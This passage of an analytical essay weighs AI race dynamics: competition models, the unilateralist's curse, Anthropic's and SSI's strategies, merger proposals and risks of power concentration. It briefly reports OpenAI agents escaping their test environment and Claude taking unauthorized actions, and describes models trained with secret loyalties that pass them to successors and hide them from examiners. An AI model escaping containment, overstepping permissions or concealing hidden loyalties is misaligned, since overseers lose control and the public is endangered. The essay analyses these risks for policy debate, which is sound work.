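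3. The cut hurts the team only if it was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/*n*. The expected loss is ε/*n*.
4. At the Nash equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so *s* = μ/(*en*).

If μ is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero. Otherwise it is 1 − μ/(*en*).

The number of teams affects only the third step. A team with one rival expects to win half the time, so its own precautions will matter half the time. With four rivals, it expects to win one time in five. Cutting corners gains it as much speed as before, but its precautions are now much less likely to matter.

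When μ = 1, two teams with enmity 0.5 carry no risk. If their enmity rises to 1, the risk is 50 percent, and with three more teams it is 80 percent. Fear of a rival therefore raises the risk in two ways. It increases enmity (*e*) among the teams already racing, and when it persuades somebody to found another company, it also increases the number of teams (*n*). Even if enmity stayed at 0.5, going from two teams to five would raise the risk from zero to 60 percent.

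Testimony from the 2026 trial suggests that fear of this kind can push a developer toward haste. Field and Lopatto reported in The Verge on Joshua Achiam's account of Musk's farewell meeting with OpenAI's staff. Achiam recalled Musk worrying aloud about what would happen if DeepMind reached AGI first, and understood him to want a race toward it. Achiam thought the proposal "obviously unsafe and reckless." His account needs some caution because he gave it eight years later, in a trial between Musk and OpenAI, but it fits what Musk wrote in his emails at the time of the meeting.

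### When more teams are safer

The result changes if teams know something about capability. The table gives the chance of disaster from the model's formulas in each case.

| μ | Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
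| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

With μ at 4, enmity (*e*) at 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability (*x*), five teams are slightly safer than two. A team that knows it is strong takes full care because it expects to win without gambling. A team whose capability is below a certain cutoff chooses safety *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), where *n* is the number of teams, so the weakest teams gamble most. Armstrong and colleagues explain this exception, in which more teams are safer, by noting that a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

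That explanation is correct but incomplete, because extra rivals also raise the cutoff. At enmity 0.5, a team with one rival takes full care at capability 1.5 or above, while a team with four rivals does so only at 3 or above. The winner therefore cuts some corners 24 percent of the time with five teams and 14 percent of the time with two. But when the winner of a five-team race falls short of the cutoff, it is usually only by a little, so the average chance of disaster in those cases is one in six, against one in three with two teams. This lower chance just outweighs the more frequent corner-cutting, making disaster slightly less likely overall with five teams than with two.

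This exception is narrow. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only if μ is above about 3.8, where the risk with two teams is already only about 5 percent. If the fear that brings in three new teams also raises enmity to 1, the risk rises from 4.7 to 33 percent.

When all capabilities are public, extra teams always make things worse. Suppose the leader has safety *s* and is ahead of the second team in capability by Δ. To overtake the leader, the second team must cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected score of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. The leader can deter it only by keeping *s* at or below Δ/*e*. For example, a leader who is 0.2 ahead at enmity 0.5 cuts its safety to 0.4. More teams usually mean a smaller gap between the top two, which makes the leader less careful.

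Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to the no-information case, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. In 2026, companies can read independent tests of one another's models within days of release, and the leaders are close in capability. That looks more like the public-information case, although each company can still hide what it has not released.

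One participant in the LessWrong discussion drew the opposite lesson, that a developer can risk slowing down if it knows how far along its competitors are. Arms-control treaties between Russia and the United States likewise depended on verification. The model leaves this out because its teams cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes trust and agreement harder, so their result is a poor argument for hiding progress if a treaty is possible.

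### What the model leaves out

The model compares a world of two teams with a world of five, but no team in it decides whether to enter. A founder making that decision needs to know what would happen if they stayed out. If somebody else would start a similar company next year, staying out delays the additional rival by a year at most.

Like the two-company example, the model has only one winner, and a safe AI controlled by a dictator counts as a success. The model can therefore show how much a counterweight might increase the risk of an accident, but it doesn't include the value of the protection from tyranny that the counterweight is supposed to provide.

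The model assumes that all teams share the same enmity and the same view of disaster, so it excludes the case of a newcomer that cares more about safety than the rest. Nobody has measured μ or *e* for real companies, so the percentages indicate whether risk rises or falls and are not forecasts. Later models drop some of these assumptions, and some reach different conclusions about adding competitors.

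### The most alarmed person decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how too many developers could emerge even without enmity, among people who all want the best for everyone. The *unilateralist's curse* arises when each of several people can take a step that affects everybody, and each acts on their own judgment of whether it would do good. Even if the step is harmful, one person who misjudges it badly enough will still take it.

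In one model, *N* people each estimate the true value *V* of an initiative, with a random error, and go ahead if their estimate is above zero. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one person goes ahead is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*. Suppose that founding another AI company would be harmful, with *V* = −1, and that the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would found the company by mistake 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one person founds it rises to about 50 percent with four people and 82 percent with ten.

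The four people in this example need not be selfish or biased, and their average estimate may be close to the truth. But the decision rests with the person whose estimate is highest, who will tend to be unusually alarmed about the current leader or unusually optimistic about their own company. The formula covers only whether somebody acts, but in AI each further founder who makes the same mistake adds another competitor.

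Among the examples Bostrom and colleagues give, Joseph Rotblat's story is the closest to the founders' situation. In 1939 Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realized that splitting uranium could cause an enormously powerful chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

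### The remedy and the replies to it

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which a person in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They describe several ways to do this, such as sharing evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If people can't talk, each can ask what the initiative is probably worth if their own estimate is the most favorable in the group. In one version of the model, where good and bad initiatives are equally common, the threshold above which a person should act on their estimate rises from zero when they are on their own to 0.54 when one other person could also act, and to 1 when three others could.

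People can also keep their own opinions but defer to the group when they act. American microbiologists did this in 1974, when they halted research on recombinant DNA until they could settle the safety questions together at the Asilomar conference the following February. If no such meeting is possible, a would-be founder can imagine a vote among everyone able to start a similar company, and go ahead only if a majority would approve.

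It is hard to say who should vote. In 2015, Google would have had a commercial reason to vote against OpenAI, and anyone hoping to run an AI company would have had a reason to vote for it. Limiting the vote to those with the means to build AGI would have excluded people who never acquired the means because they thought building it was a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues notice this problem and consider giving a vote to everyone the decision affects, but leave the question open.

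"The Unilateralist's Curse" also raises the strongest objection to its own argument. Much of what people now call progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably have lost a vote among officials on whether to leak the Pentagon Papers. The paper answers that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so conformist that the curse pushed them toward a better balance.

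*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, goes further. It argues that pressure to conform is still strong, so a general rule of deference would slow progress almost everywhere, and that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to the specific harm it would do. Some commenters replied that past successes are a poor guide because new technology can now do irreversible damage. Another pointed out that the curse assumes shared values, and that Galileo and the Church did not disagree merely because one of them had misjudged the common good. The same is true of Musk and Page if they really did disagree about whether humans should matter more than digital minds.

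Stuart Armstrong, who built the race model, thought the curse was real but usually harmless. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016), he points out that most startups fail, but that a market economy needs people to start them anyway, because customers, regulators and rivals weed out the bad ideas afterward. The curse matters where nothing weeds out bad ideas: rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technology. Armstrong says future AI combines all three, and he asks for extra caution there.

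A founder can still object to the comparison because the formula assumes that an initiative has the same value whoever carries it out. People who start a rival AI company nearly always believe that theirs will be better run than the next one. The curse applies to that belief too, since the person who goes ahead will tend to be the one who most overrates their own company. But it applies equally to the developer already in front. DeepMind's founders did not need anyone's agreement to start the company in 2010, and if starting it was a mistake, later founders do not correct it by holding back.

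## The case for a careful newcomer

Someone can accept that a new competitor makes the others hurry and still have reason to start one, if it would be much more careful than the rest and they would copy its precautions. Anthropic is the main test of this. Its seven founders left OpenAI together at the start of 2021, and their early statements made a more modest case than the company makes now.

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said the founders wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a small group that agreed about AI and safety. Her brother Dario said the bet was that larger models and safety research belonged together, and that they wanted an organization that would make every strategic decision with that bet in mind. The founders did not describe OpenAI as a would-be dictator.

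The bet required large models because some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. In Dario Amodei's example, a model with five billion parameters always failed to add two- or three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion got 70 or 80 percent of the sums right. Researchers who study only small models could miss a dangerous ability that appears this way.

He also said Anthropic should not be "racing ahead," building models far bigger than anyone else's or stirring up excitement about them. Models "reasonably close to state of the art" would be enough for the safety work, he said, and the company would try to set a good example.

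In May 2021, Anthropic announced its first $124 million in funding (Anthropic, 2021). Two of the investors, Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, had already been involved in the events around OpenAI's founding. Amodei said in the announcement that he expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term," but also that Anthropic would build more capable systems and then deploy them, so products were part of the plan from the start.

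In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses to shape its models' values, the company acknowledges that it is peculiar to build a technology it considers potentially among the most dangerous in history. It calls this "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Anthropic considers commercial success central to its mission because it pays for frontier research and brings influence over policy and industry norms.

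Altman had started from the same premise in 2015, but he planned to beat Google. Anthropic's strategy can work even if another developer wins, as long as the winner has copied enough of what Anthropic does.

### How the race to the top should work

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives three reasons to expect other companies to copy Anthropic's safety practices. They can adopt safety methods once Anthropic publishes them. Responsible practices attract talented people, so rivals have to match those practices to hire them. Detailed public reports on risk also help outsiders oversee the whole industry. He denies that the strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI."

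Amodei's most specific evidence comes from hiring. Many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few do, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He is describing his own success, and he names neither the practices nor the companies.

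Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but sees a weakness. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices whether or not they care about them, so a rival may get a false impression of what attracts people. That impression could still improve the rival's behavior, at least until the rival learned it was false.

Amodei admits there is "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can pull others upward more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." In a footnote he says that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead, since Anthropic's current course draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. To answer him, Amodei would need to show how much influence Anthropic would lose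 in second place, and that losing it would do more harm than accelerating the field.

### When a careful newcomer lowers the risk

Suppose, for illustration, that whichever existing developer wins the race has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. A newcomer would have a 10 percent chance if it won, and it would win one time in four. If the rivals did not react at all, the total risk would be:

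- 0.25 × 10% = 2.5% from races the newcomer wins
- 0.75 × 20% = 15% from races a rival wins
- 17.5% in total, down from 20%

The newcomer has lowered the risk by 2.5 points. Now suppose its presence makes the rivals less careful and raises their risk by *x* points. Rivals win three-quarters of the time, so this adds 0.75*x* points to the total. The newcomer therefore helps only if 0.75*x* is less than 2.5, which means *x* must be below about 3.3.

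More generally, if the rivals' risk is *r*, the newcomer's risk is *q*, and its chance of winning is *p*, the break-even point is *p*(*r* − *q*)/(1 − *p*). The table keeps *r* at 20 percent.

| Newcomer's chance of winning | Newcomer's own risk | Break-even rise in rivals' risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 1.1 points |
| 1 in 4 | 10% | 3.3 points |
| 1 in 4 | 15% | 1.7 points |
| 1 in 4 | 18% | 0.7 points |
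| 1 in 2 | 10% | 10 points |

A newcomer with a better chance of winning can justify provoking its rivals more, which is a reason to be strong. But a stronger newcomer also alarms its rivals more, so *x* will probably rise with *p*.

The hardest number to know is *x*, because measuring it would require comparing the rivals with how they would have acted if the newcomer did not exist. Outside evaluators can judge a company's own risk more directly, by examining its models and its record of incidents. Even the sign of *x* is uncertain, because it combines the harm from extra haste with the benefit from copied safety practices. If haste adds 5 points, the newcomer helps slightly when copying removes 2 points but does harm when copying removes only 1.

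People careful enough to start a safer company might instead have made existing developers safer by staying at their old employer. If Anthropic's founders could have reduced the existing developers' risk from 20 to 18 percent from inside OpenAI, the newcomer would have to beat 18 percent, and the break-even point would fall from 3.3 points to about 0.7. They would have needed enough influence at OpenAI to do this, and they left because they wanted an organization devoted entirely to their approach.

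The arithmetic also assumes a single winner. If several developers hold powerful AI at once, as supporters of a balance of power hope, any of them can cause a shared catastrophe. Suppose the existing developers together have a 20 percent chance of causing one, and the newcomer independently has a 10 percent chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 28 percent. To bring it back to 20 percent, the newcomer would have to cut the others' risk to about 11 percent. Being safer than the others is therefore not enough to justify a newcomer, which must also reduce their risk enough to offset the risk it adds.

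### A newcomer that tried to stay out of the product race

Ilya Sutskever tried another way of being careful when he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. The company had one goal and one product, and promised to "scale in peace." According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), SSI would not chase frequent product updates or compete on model rankings. 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, describes the plan as going straight to safe superintelligence with no intermediate products. SSI then went two years without publishing any research.

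A company that releases nothing gives its rivals less to react to, which should keep *x* small, but it also gives them nothing to copy. SSI has no published safety methods, no customers and no risk reports for regulators to read, so it can lower the total risk only by winning the race. That takes computing power, and the people who pay for it usually want something in return.

In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake in SSI, which still had no product. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that SSI said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) puts the investment at about $5 billion of the $7 billion SSI has raised, and reports an estimate that some investors were pressing Sutskever for progress toward a launch. SSI's backers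 also include Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Investor Gavin Baker said in August that SSI's first model would come out by the end of the month, but news outlets had reported no launch by mid-September. If SSI sells a language model that competes with Claude and GPT, it will have abandoned its plan to skip intermediate products. Its two years without a product show that a company can stay out of the product race while investors are patient, but SSI's promise will be harder to keep now that it has raised billions more.

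### Whether safety practices have spread

Safety frameworks are the most visible practice Anthropic shares with its rivals. A framework sets out which protections a company will add as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a trial version of its own framework that December. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a LessWrong post written while Google DeepMind was still working on its framework, lists xAI, Meta and DeepSeek as having no public safety policies. Google, Meta and xAI have since published frameworks.

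The order fits Amodei's account, but Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that shared regulatory pressure could also explain why the frameworks are similar. Developers faced plenty of that pressure. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks, and California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish them.

Regulation and Anthropic's example are partly connected causes, though. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post defending Anthropic's revised policy, argues that a practice is politically and practically easier to require by law when many developers already follow it. Amodei also says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version. If these claims are right, some of the pressure on rivals came from Anthropic.

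System cards, the reports developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks, are weaker evidence. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023, before Anthropic had a scaling policy, and Google researchers had proposed the related "model card" several years earlier. Anthropic may have made these reports more detailed, but developers did not need a careful newcomer to start writing them.

Staged release has a similarly mixed history. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes both OpenAI and Anthropic releasing some models to selected partners first. OpenAI had already released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, when Amodei worked there, because it worried about mass-produced false content (凤凰网, *阿莫迪*, 2026). In 2026, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks's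 *AISN #77* (2026). The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two of its models. Anthropic's decision that spring to hold back a model with strong hacking abilities may have shown officials what to ask for, but that is a guess.

Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to a company, are too recent to judge. They are modeled on the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them in September 2026, without waiting for its rivals, and by November the company had begun working with some. He says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated similar steps across the industry, though that doesn't mean other companies have adopted them. Anthropic went first and can be compared with its rivals a year from now.

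In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the strategy "deeply flawed" but concedes part of the argument for it, that Anthropic has probably made some competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been. This claim is more persuasive from a critic than from Amodei.

Even so, copied practices matter to the break-even calculation only if they reduce the rivals' risk. OpenAI had had a safety framework for more than two years when its agents escaped their test environment in July 2026. Anthropic had similar but less severe incidents, so the original practices also have limits. The evidence that documents and procedures have spread is fairly good, but the calculation depends on how many points of risk they have removed, which is unknown.

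### Whether competition changed the newcomer

Anthropic has grown far beyond the research company it was in 2021. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and raised $81.34 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, 凤凰网 reports. The amount raised was more than 650 times that of its first funding round. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported the same month that the company was developing its AI twice as quickly as the year before.

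Critics think Anthropic broke an understanding. *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?* summarizes the accusation that the company's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. Amodei publicly described a similar limit in 2022, but as his view of what Anthropic should do rather than as a promise.

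The company's strategy has changed since then. In October 2026 Amodei wrote that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" when the company practicing it is at the frontier, and called this a lesson he had learned repeatedly. That may well be true, but it is also the lesson that a company with investors and competitors would find most convenient. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic changed its plan because of the evidence or the pressure.

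Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had listed nine reasons to doubt that Anthropic was acting as a force for caution. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Calvin's list included $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a revised safety policy that dropped unilateral commitments to slow or stop. He also objected to a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law, and to the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place." A month later, Amodei wrote in a footnote that the race to the top still works from behind, which is hard to reconcile with that comment.

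Amodei responded by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. They included the work on SB 53, strict safeguards against biological weapons, a refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, and support for limits on chip exports. He treated the computing deals and research spending as ordinary business and argued that the revised policy provided necessary flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill and the "second place" comment better.

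The delay of Mythos, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, is the strongest item on his list. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic had these models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. Amodei thinks the delay probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." A company that cared only about winning would have been unlikely to wait that long. But the delay did not necessarily slow Anthropic's research, since the company could keep working on its next models.

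Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's sacrifices were large, though he thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them. His deeper objection is that Anthropic can be the best of the available developers and still not be good enough. In the arithmetic, this puts the newcomer's own risk much closer to its rivals' than its founders believe. If that risk is 18 percent instead of 10, the newcomer can raise its rivals' risk by only 0.7 points before it does more harm than good.

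A careful newcomer could limit the damage by dropping out of the race if its strategy stopped working. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, an outsider's account of the company's early thinking, says this was part of the plan. Investors were to have very little influence over internal decisions, so Anthropic could switch to a strategy that did not require keeping up with the top developers. But by June 2026 the company was arguing that frontier development needed to pause but that it could not pause alone because other developers were less cautious. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* compares this to lip service.

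The company's reply is partly convincing, because a developer that stops alone gives up its influence and leaves the race to the others. But the company could give the same reply at every stage, however dangerous the race becomes. Amodei has since taken some voluntary steps to slow down, and he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He has not said what evidence would lead it to that conclusion.

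## The case for merging projects or sharing their results

A developer that is afraid to stop alone could join a competitor instead. Mergers leave fewer developers racing, and if all of them merged, the one that remained would have nobody to beat and could go slowly. Hassabis wanted something like this for DeepMind before OpenAI existed.

### One team, finishing slowly

Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis. According to passages quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*, Hassabis thought the best chance of safe AI was a *singleton*, a single project with no serious competitor. He imagined gathering an elite group of scientists in a secluded research center to work only on safe superintelligence. Mallaby describes the idea as a mixture of the Manhattan Project's camp in New Mexico and the secret space station in the *Ender's Game*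 novels, which Hassabis loved.

Hassabis said on DeepMind's podcast in 2022 that as systems came close to general intelligence, it might be best to stop improving their performance and study them in detail, perhaps even proving mathematically what they could and could not do. He hoped the world's best scientists would put their work aside to help, and had already raised the idea with the mathematician Terence Tao.

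Only a team with a long lead can risk a pause like that, and the lead depends on the best people agreeing to work together. OpenAI's launch showed that they would not. The reviewer blames the egos that AI attracted, but disagrees with Mallaby, who leans toward thinking a race was inevitable. The reviewer's reason is that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now have signed nuclear treaties. That is a fair point about governments, but it applies less to a few researchers and investors who could each start a company without asking anyone.

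The plan was also vague about ownership. Once Google had bought DeepMind, a single team under Hassabis would have belonged to Google, which could have decided when the careful period was over.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI publicly committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It worried about the last stage of AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years, and OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements.

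Such a promise could reduce racing long before anyone had to keep it. A leader that expected OpenAI's help at the end would not need to hurry to stay ahead of OpenAI, and it would have a reason to be visibly careful, since only a careful project qualified. But the leader had to believe the promise, and OpenAI would decide who was careful enough. In 2018 the most likely beneficiary was DeepMind. Seven months before the charter came out, Sutskever and Brockman had written that they feared Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, so it is hard to imagine them giving him their research.

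The clause is also weak in a close race, where it would do the most good. It applies when another project gets close to AGI before OpenAI does. If two developers are about even, each can believe it is ahead, and then neither has to stop.

In 2019, while OpenAI was negotiating its first big investment from Microsoft, Dario Amodei, who still worked at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled, in a *New Yorker* passage that Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes. Tech Brew traces part of this story to Amodei's own notes, and he now runs OpenAI's main competitor, so this is one side's account.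 Eighty percent may also be too high, because OpenAI could have stopped competing and shared its research without merging, and a veto on mergers would not obviously have prevented that.

The charter on OpenAI's website still contained the clause in June 2026. But the new principles OpenAI published that April did not mention stepping aside for anyone (Euronews, 2026). I'd give the promise little weight as a prediction of what the company would do, particularly since Altman told employees in October 2026 that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors.

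After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it discussed merging the company with Anthropic under Anthropic's leadership. This is the closest two frontier developers have come to a merger, and it had nothing to do with the clause. Sutskever, who was on the board, said in a 2025 deposition that he had been very unhappy about the idea, and that it went no further after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

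### What a merger would change

The most obvious benefit of a merger is one fewer rival, which in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues usually makes the remaining teams more careful. If all the companies merged, the new company would also take into account their entire loss from a shared catastrophe, whereas each company alone considers only its own share.

The second benefit is a longer lead. Suppose company A would finish in 20 months, B in 21 and C in 26. A can spend less than a month on extra testing before B overtakes it. If A and B merge and the joint project still needs 20 months, it can spend almost six months on testing and finish ahead of C. Pooling their chips might shorten the project to 17 months, which would leave almost nine months for testing. The longer lead helps only if the merged company uses it for testing. If it launches at month 17 instead, the merger will have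 reduced the number of competitors but sped up the race.

Merging projects would also make inspection easier. Outside evaluators would have one training plan to follow and one set of data centers to visit, and safety researchers would no longer keep useful results from one another. But evaluators now learn a good deal by comparing companies. If every developer but one can detect a certain kind of deception in its models, evaluators can ask that developer why it can't. With a single developer, they would have no other company to show them what better practice looks like.

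The mergers that technology companies usually make don't have these effects. A merger lowers the number of frontier developers only if both parties are frontier developers. SpaceX was a rocket company when it bought xAI in February 2026, so the deal gave xAI a richer owner but left the number of developers unchanged. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued that September over an alleged agreement to slow AI down, naming SpaceXAI as a defendant alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Microsoft's hiring of most of the startup Inflection AI's staff in 2024 looked more like consolidation, because Inflection stopped competing at the frontier, but Microsoft then used the team to train large models of its own.

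A merger between two of the leaders would count, but competition law is an obstacle. Stan reports that Amodei thought companies would need an antitrust waiver just to coordinate their pace. Regulators are unlikely to be more lenient about a merger of OpenAI and Google.

### Proposals for a single project

Hassabis's idea is still being discussed, now in a version that involves governments. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported in October 2026 that Altman had described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed. One, which he called the "Demis plan," would work like CERN, the physics laboratory that European governments run together. The main AI companies would merge or channel their research through one international consortium, which would supply models to the participating countries (The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames,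 including one company dominating all rivals* (2026)).

Altman preferred another proposal, an international inspection agency, which would leave the companies separate. According to 龙 in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, Altman said OpenAI would have to decide within a year which path to promote, and admitted that both needed large-scale coordination between companies or governments.

In the remaining proposal, one developer builds AI that improves itself and uses the wealth it produces to "melt everyone else's GPUs," the chips that AI runs on. Altman called that terrible and said he had included it only for completeness. Like a full merger, it would leave only one developer. The two outcomes differ in whether the other developers agreed and kept any say in what happened next, so anyone proposing a single project has to explain who would govern it.

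Some supporters of a single AI project want it to slow development down, while others want it to speed development up. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium as a way to go slower. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and governments would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wanted to go faster. In November 2024 it recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI before China. Supporters of consolidation therefore can't tell which goal a government has just from hearing that it is considering "one project".

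Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought published the most careful analysis of the narrower version, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, in December 2024. They compared a single Western project, probably under the US government, with several competing ones. They thought a single project would end the race within the West, but they were unsure how it would affect the race with China. The United States might slow down if it had a secure lead. It might also speed up because it had pooled its resources, and China might take the project as a sign that it had to do the same.

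They were also unsure about theft. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and could get the government's help, but it would also be the most valuable target in the world, and China would try harder to break in. They were surest about the effect on power. A single project would face no Western competitor, have closer ties to the government and probably share less with everyone outside it. They tentatively opposed centralizing and thought people should look for ways to make a world with several projects safer.

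Their conclusion depends on judging which danger is larger, and they estimate neither. Someone who thinks accidents are the bigger danger could accept nearly everything they wrote and still favor a single project. But that person would need some confidence that China would not respond by racing harder, and they give no reason for it.

### If only one developer is left

The main objection to consolidation is that it creates the situation the founders of OpenAI were trying to prevent. A complete merger puts one organization in control of everything by design, whereas a race only might end that way. Employees who object to the merged project's work have no comparable employer to go to, customers who distrust its models can't switch, and no outside system is strong enough to check its work. Euronews quotes Altman writing that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that makes people do crazy things,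 and that the only solution is to share the technology so that no one has the ring. A single project would create that concentrated power and then have to decide who holds it.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how someone might use AI to seize a country. They point out that this has always taken many people, because soldiers have to follow the order and officials have to keep the state running. Coups fail when enough of them refuse. If AI can do their jobs, their refusal no longer stops the coup.

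One route is open loyalty, in which a head of state replaces soldiers and civil servants, perhaps for respectable reasons such as cost or speed, with AI systems that obey the leader. This need not break any law until the leader gives an illegal order and the systems carry it out.

Another is secret loyalty, where someone with enough access at the developer trains a model to serve that person's interests while appearing to serve everyone's. The model then helps to design its successors and passes the loyalty on to them. If the army uses those successors for drones or logistics, its systems will secretly serve that person too. Catching this would require examining the training process closely, and a model far more capable than its examiners might hide the loyalty well.

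The last route, which needs no special loyalty, is for a few people inside the project to keep its strongest abilities to themselves. They could then have the equivalent of a vast staff of expert hackers, strategists and weapons designers, while their opponents have only the AI that was on the market a year earlier.

A single developer makes the second and third routes much easier. If the army buys from three companies, a hidden loyalty in one company's models compromises only part of the army's equipment, and the other companies' models can help search for it. If three companies have similar abilities, a small group in one of them can't count on being a year ahead of everyone else. For the first route, the number of developers matters less than who controls the army, but a government project would put the head of state much closer to the technology than a private project would.

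Having several developers doesn't guarantee safety from any of this. More developers means more places where somebody might try it, and if AI begins to improve itself quickly, one developer could leave the others behind without any merger. The objection is strongest if developers would otherwise stay roughly equal. If one is going to dominate anyway, a single project planned with rules may be better than one that emerges by accident without them.

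Davidson and his co-authors suggest some rules: developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders audit those models for secret loyalties, and give several independent bodies access to the strongest systems. A supporter of merging can accept these rules and write them into the project's founding documents. We can judge partly from experience whether such documents constrain the people who pay for the computers, and DeepMind has more of that experience than anyone.

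### DeepMind's attempts to win independence from Google

DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014 because it needed money and computing power. The *Book review* says that Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google, but that he disliked fundraising and Google credibly promised enough computing power. Facebook had offered more money, but Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg didn't seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

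As part of the sale, Google agreed to an ethics and safety board. Mustafa Suleyman, another of DeepMind's founders, pressed hardest for this kind of oversight. The board's only known meeting was the 2015 gathering at SpaceX.

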